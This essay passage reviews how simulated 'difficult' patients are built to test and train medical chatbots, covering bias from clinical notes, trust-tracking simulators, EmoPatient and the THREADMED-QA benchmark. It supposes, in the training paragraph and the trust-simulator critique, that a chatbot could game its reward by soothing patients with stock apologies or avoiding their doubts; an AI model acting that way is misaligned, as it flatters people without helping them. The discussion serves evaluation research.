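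The label "difficult" also depends on more than the patient's manner. In the pooled studies of difficult encounters, clinicians applied it more often to patients with anxiety, depression or chronic pain. A person with chronic pain who has seen five doctors without getting help may sound impatient and distrustful for good reason. If a researcher scripts the manner without that history, a reasonable complaint looks like a personality trait.

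A clinician's judgement can also enter the simulation through the case record. Kyung and colleagues took details of patients' symptoms and lives from hospital notes. A note might say that a woman "claims" to be in severe pain or is "noncompliant" with her medicines. "Claims" casts doubt on her account, and "noncompliant" leaves out whether she could afford the medicines. A language model given this note may play her as evasive or careless, and a doctor model may then treat her that way. If clinicians use such words more often for some groups of patients, the simulated patients will show the same difference. Researchers could reduce the risk by replacing these words with what happened, such as "stopped taking the tablets in March because of the cost".

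The Diagnosis Avoider script gives a reason for the patient's behaviour instead of just labelling it. The instructions describe the patient as scared, not stupid, and one sample line is "Sorry I'm not trying to be difficult I'm just scared". A doctor model can respond to that fear. PatientSim gives no such reason for its distrustful patient's behaviour, so the doctor model can only try to overcome the distrust.

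The framing matters more when developers use simulated patients to train chatbots as well as test them. Mansouri and colleagues suggest that VeriSim could generate conversations for training medical models to cope with communication noise. They also write that barriers such as memory gaps and stigma "are not merely 'noise' to be filtered out", but training that rewards only the correct diagnosis does not discourage a model from treating them that way. The model could learn to avoid a patient's doubts because discussing them takes up turns. If the reward depended on the patient calming down, the model could learn to apologise warmly without changing anything else it does.

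A complaint is sometimes the best information a chatbot gets about its own mistakes. If a patient writes "You've already asked me that", the right response depends on whether it's true. Researchers could make the complaint justified in only half of the conversations, as with the distrustful patient's objections. A model that soothes the patient in the same way every time is not taking into account whether the complaint is justified.

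### Patients whose trust can change

One remedy is to make the patient's behaviour depend on the clinician's. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which the patient's trust rises when the clinician is considerate, stays the same when neutral and falls when dismissive. The patient reveals each hidden fact only if trust is high enough and the clinician has met a condition set for that fact.

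Applied to the 45-year-old teacher with the heart attack, it might work like this:

1. The hidden fact is that a doctor once blamed her chest pain on stress. She will disclose it only if the chatbot asks about her past care and her trust is high enough.
2. The chatbot asks, "Has a doctor ever looked into this before?" The condition is met, but her trust is still low, so the software does not give the fact to the language model that writes her replies. She answers, "Why does that matter?"
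3. The chatbot explains that an earlier visit could help it judge the pain, and says that she can skip the question. The software counts this as considerate and raises her trust.
4. The chatbot asks again. Her trust has now reached the minimum, so the language model receives the fact and can mention it.

Withholding a fact from the patient model until the doctor's reply unlocks it improves on telling the model to keep a secret until the doctor earns it, because the model can't reveal a fact it doesn't have. Researchers can also see exactly which reply unlocked the fact. A separate algorithm selects the patient's behaviour in each turn from 672 combinations of feeling, attitude to the clinician, kind of reply and strength, so the patient's mood can change during the conversation.

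But the simulator's rules for trust are still guesses. A language model tracks the simulated patient's state, including the attitude to the clinician, so a chatbot might raise trust with stock phrases such as "I completely understand". Some real people find such phrases irritating, particularly from a machine. Mohta and colleagues designed the simulator for training psychiatrists and present it as work in progress, without results. Before using such a simulator to compare chatbots, researchers would need to check how quickly real people's trust changes and what changes it.

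*EmoPatient* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulator that adjusts a patient's emotions during a conversation with a doctor about the prognosis of advanced cancer. After each exchange, a second language model estimates how strong the patient's emotion is and how well the patient is coping, then sets both for the next reply. Wu and colleagues compared the simulator with a version of PatientSim that they had adapted to the same setting, using 20 cases and neutral, verbose and distrustful patients.

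When GPT-4o mini played the distrustful patients, their scores rose from 1.68 to 3.55 out of 5 for shock and from 2.25 to 3.27 for emotional breakdown. The scale measures only how strongly an emotion appears, with a 5 for a reply dominated by it, though Wu and colleagues treat the scores as measures of emotional realism. Someone who hears terrible news and quietly asks what happens next would get a 1 for shock, although many people may react that way. A judge model gave all the scores, and no clinician checked them. The results show that the simulator can make its patients more emotional, but not whether they are more realistic or simply more exaggerated.

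### Using the words of real patients

Another remedy is to replace the script with patients' own writing. For *THREADMED-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected 2,437 conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer medical questions. Each conversation contains a patient's initial question and at least two follow-ups, all answered by a professional. Five language models answered the questions in 238 of these conversations, and GPT-4o compared their answers with the professionals' replies.

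GPT-5, the best of the five models, gave a fully correct answer 41.2 per cent of the time. Its average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on the second follow-up, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3. A wrong answer at one turn made a wrong answer at the next 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely, depending on the model. These patients were worried, vague or mistaken without being told to be, so the results are good evidence that a chatbot's first answer is a poor guide to how well it will answer later questions.

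The follow-up questions have one serious flaw as a test, because the patients wrote them in reply to a professional. If the professional recommended an X-ray and the patient asked "Is the radiation safe?", the model has to answer even if it never mentioned an X-ray. Some of the decline could come from such mismatches. Munnangi and Savage therefore also ran a version in which the models saw the professional's earlier replies in place of their own. That makes the conversation coherent, but the patient still can't react to what the model writes.

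Munnangi and Savage also kept only conversations in which every question was answered, and discarded those in which patients deleted their account or posts partway through. Some of the most relevant patients, such as those who gave up in irritation or whom the professionals stopped answering, are therefore unlikely to appear. The patients had also chosen to ask strangers on the internet for medical advice, so they may trust online help more than most people do. Because the patients ask the questions and the professionals answer, the benchmark tests advice but not history-taking.

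*CPB-Bench* goes further in identifying difficult behaviour. Luo and colleagues report that it labels individual patient messages for contradiction, inaccuracy, self-diagnosis and resistance. They consider it less controlled than their own MedDialBench because it doesn't grade how severe the behaviour is, and one conversation can contain several kinds. This makes it harder to tell which behaviour caused a wrong diagnosis, but the mixture is useful for checking a persona. If patients who diagnose themselves are cooperative in most of their other messages, a script that makes them argue throughout is wrong.

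Researchers could use real messages to estimate how often people contradict themselves, resist a question or change their minds, and then adjust the simulator until its patients do so about as often. Dollis and colleagues already base each simulated patient on a real patient's question, but a language model expands the question into a full history, and the personality comes from a script.

Patients could also help write the scripts. Someone who has hidden a symptom from a doctor can explain what she was afraid of, which questions made her more guarded and what persuaded her to speak. These patients could supply the motives that PatientSim leaves out. They could also read the simulated conversations and mark lines they would never say, and they might notice a caricature that a clinician would accept. Their advice would not represent all patients, however, and people don't always know why they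 behaved as they did.

### Checking the rankings with people

None of these remedies guarantees that a chatbot that does well with simulated patients will do well with real ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers compare many systems in simulation, have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes both easy and hard ones, and report whether the systems rank in the same order. This takes much less work than repeating every conversation with people, and it tests the ranking, which is the conclusion developers are most likely to rely on.

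Checking whether a simulation ranks chatbots in the same order as humans do requires enough chatbots to be informative. Three chatbots can finish in only six orders, so a simulation with no predictive value would match the human ranking one time in six. With five chatbots, it would match one time in 120. Chatbots with close scores can also change places by chance, so it makes sense to choose ones whose simulated scores are well apart.

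For difficult personas, the researchers would also have to recruit people who really have the trait, because volunteers asked to act distrustful would still be acting. They could give a large group a questionnaire on medical mistrust, then compare how the chatbots do with people at the top and bottom of the scale. For safety, the participants could use written scenarios, as in Bean and colleagues' study, so that only the illness would be made up. The simulation would pass if the chatbots that lost the most accuracy with the distrustful persona also lost the most with the people who scored highest for mistrust.
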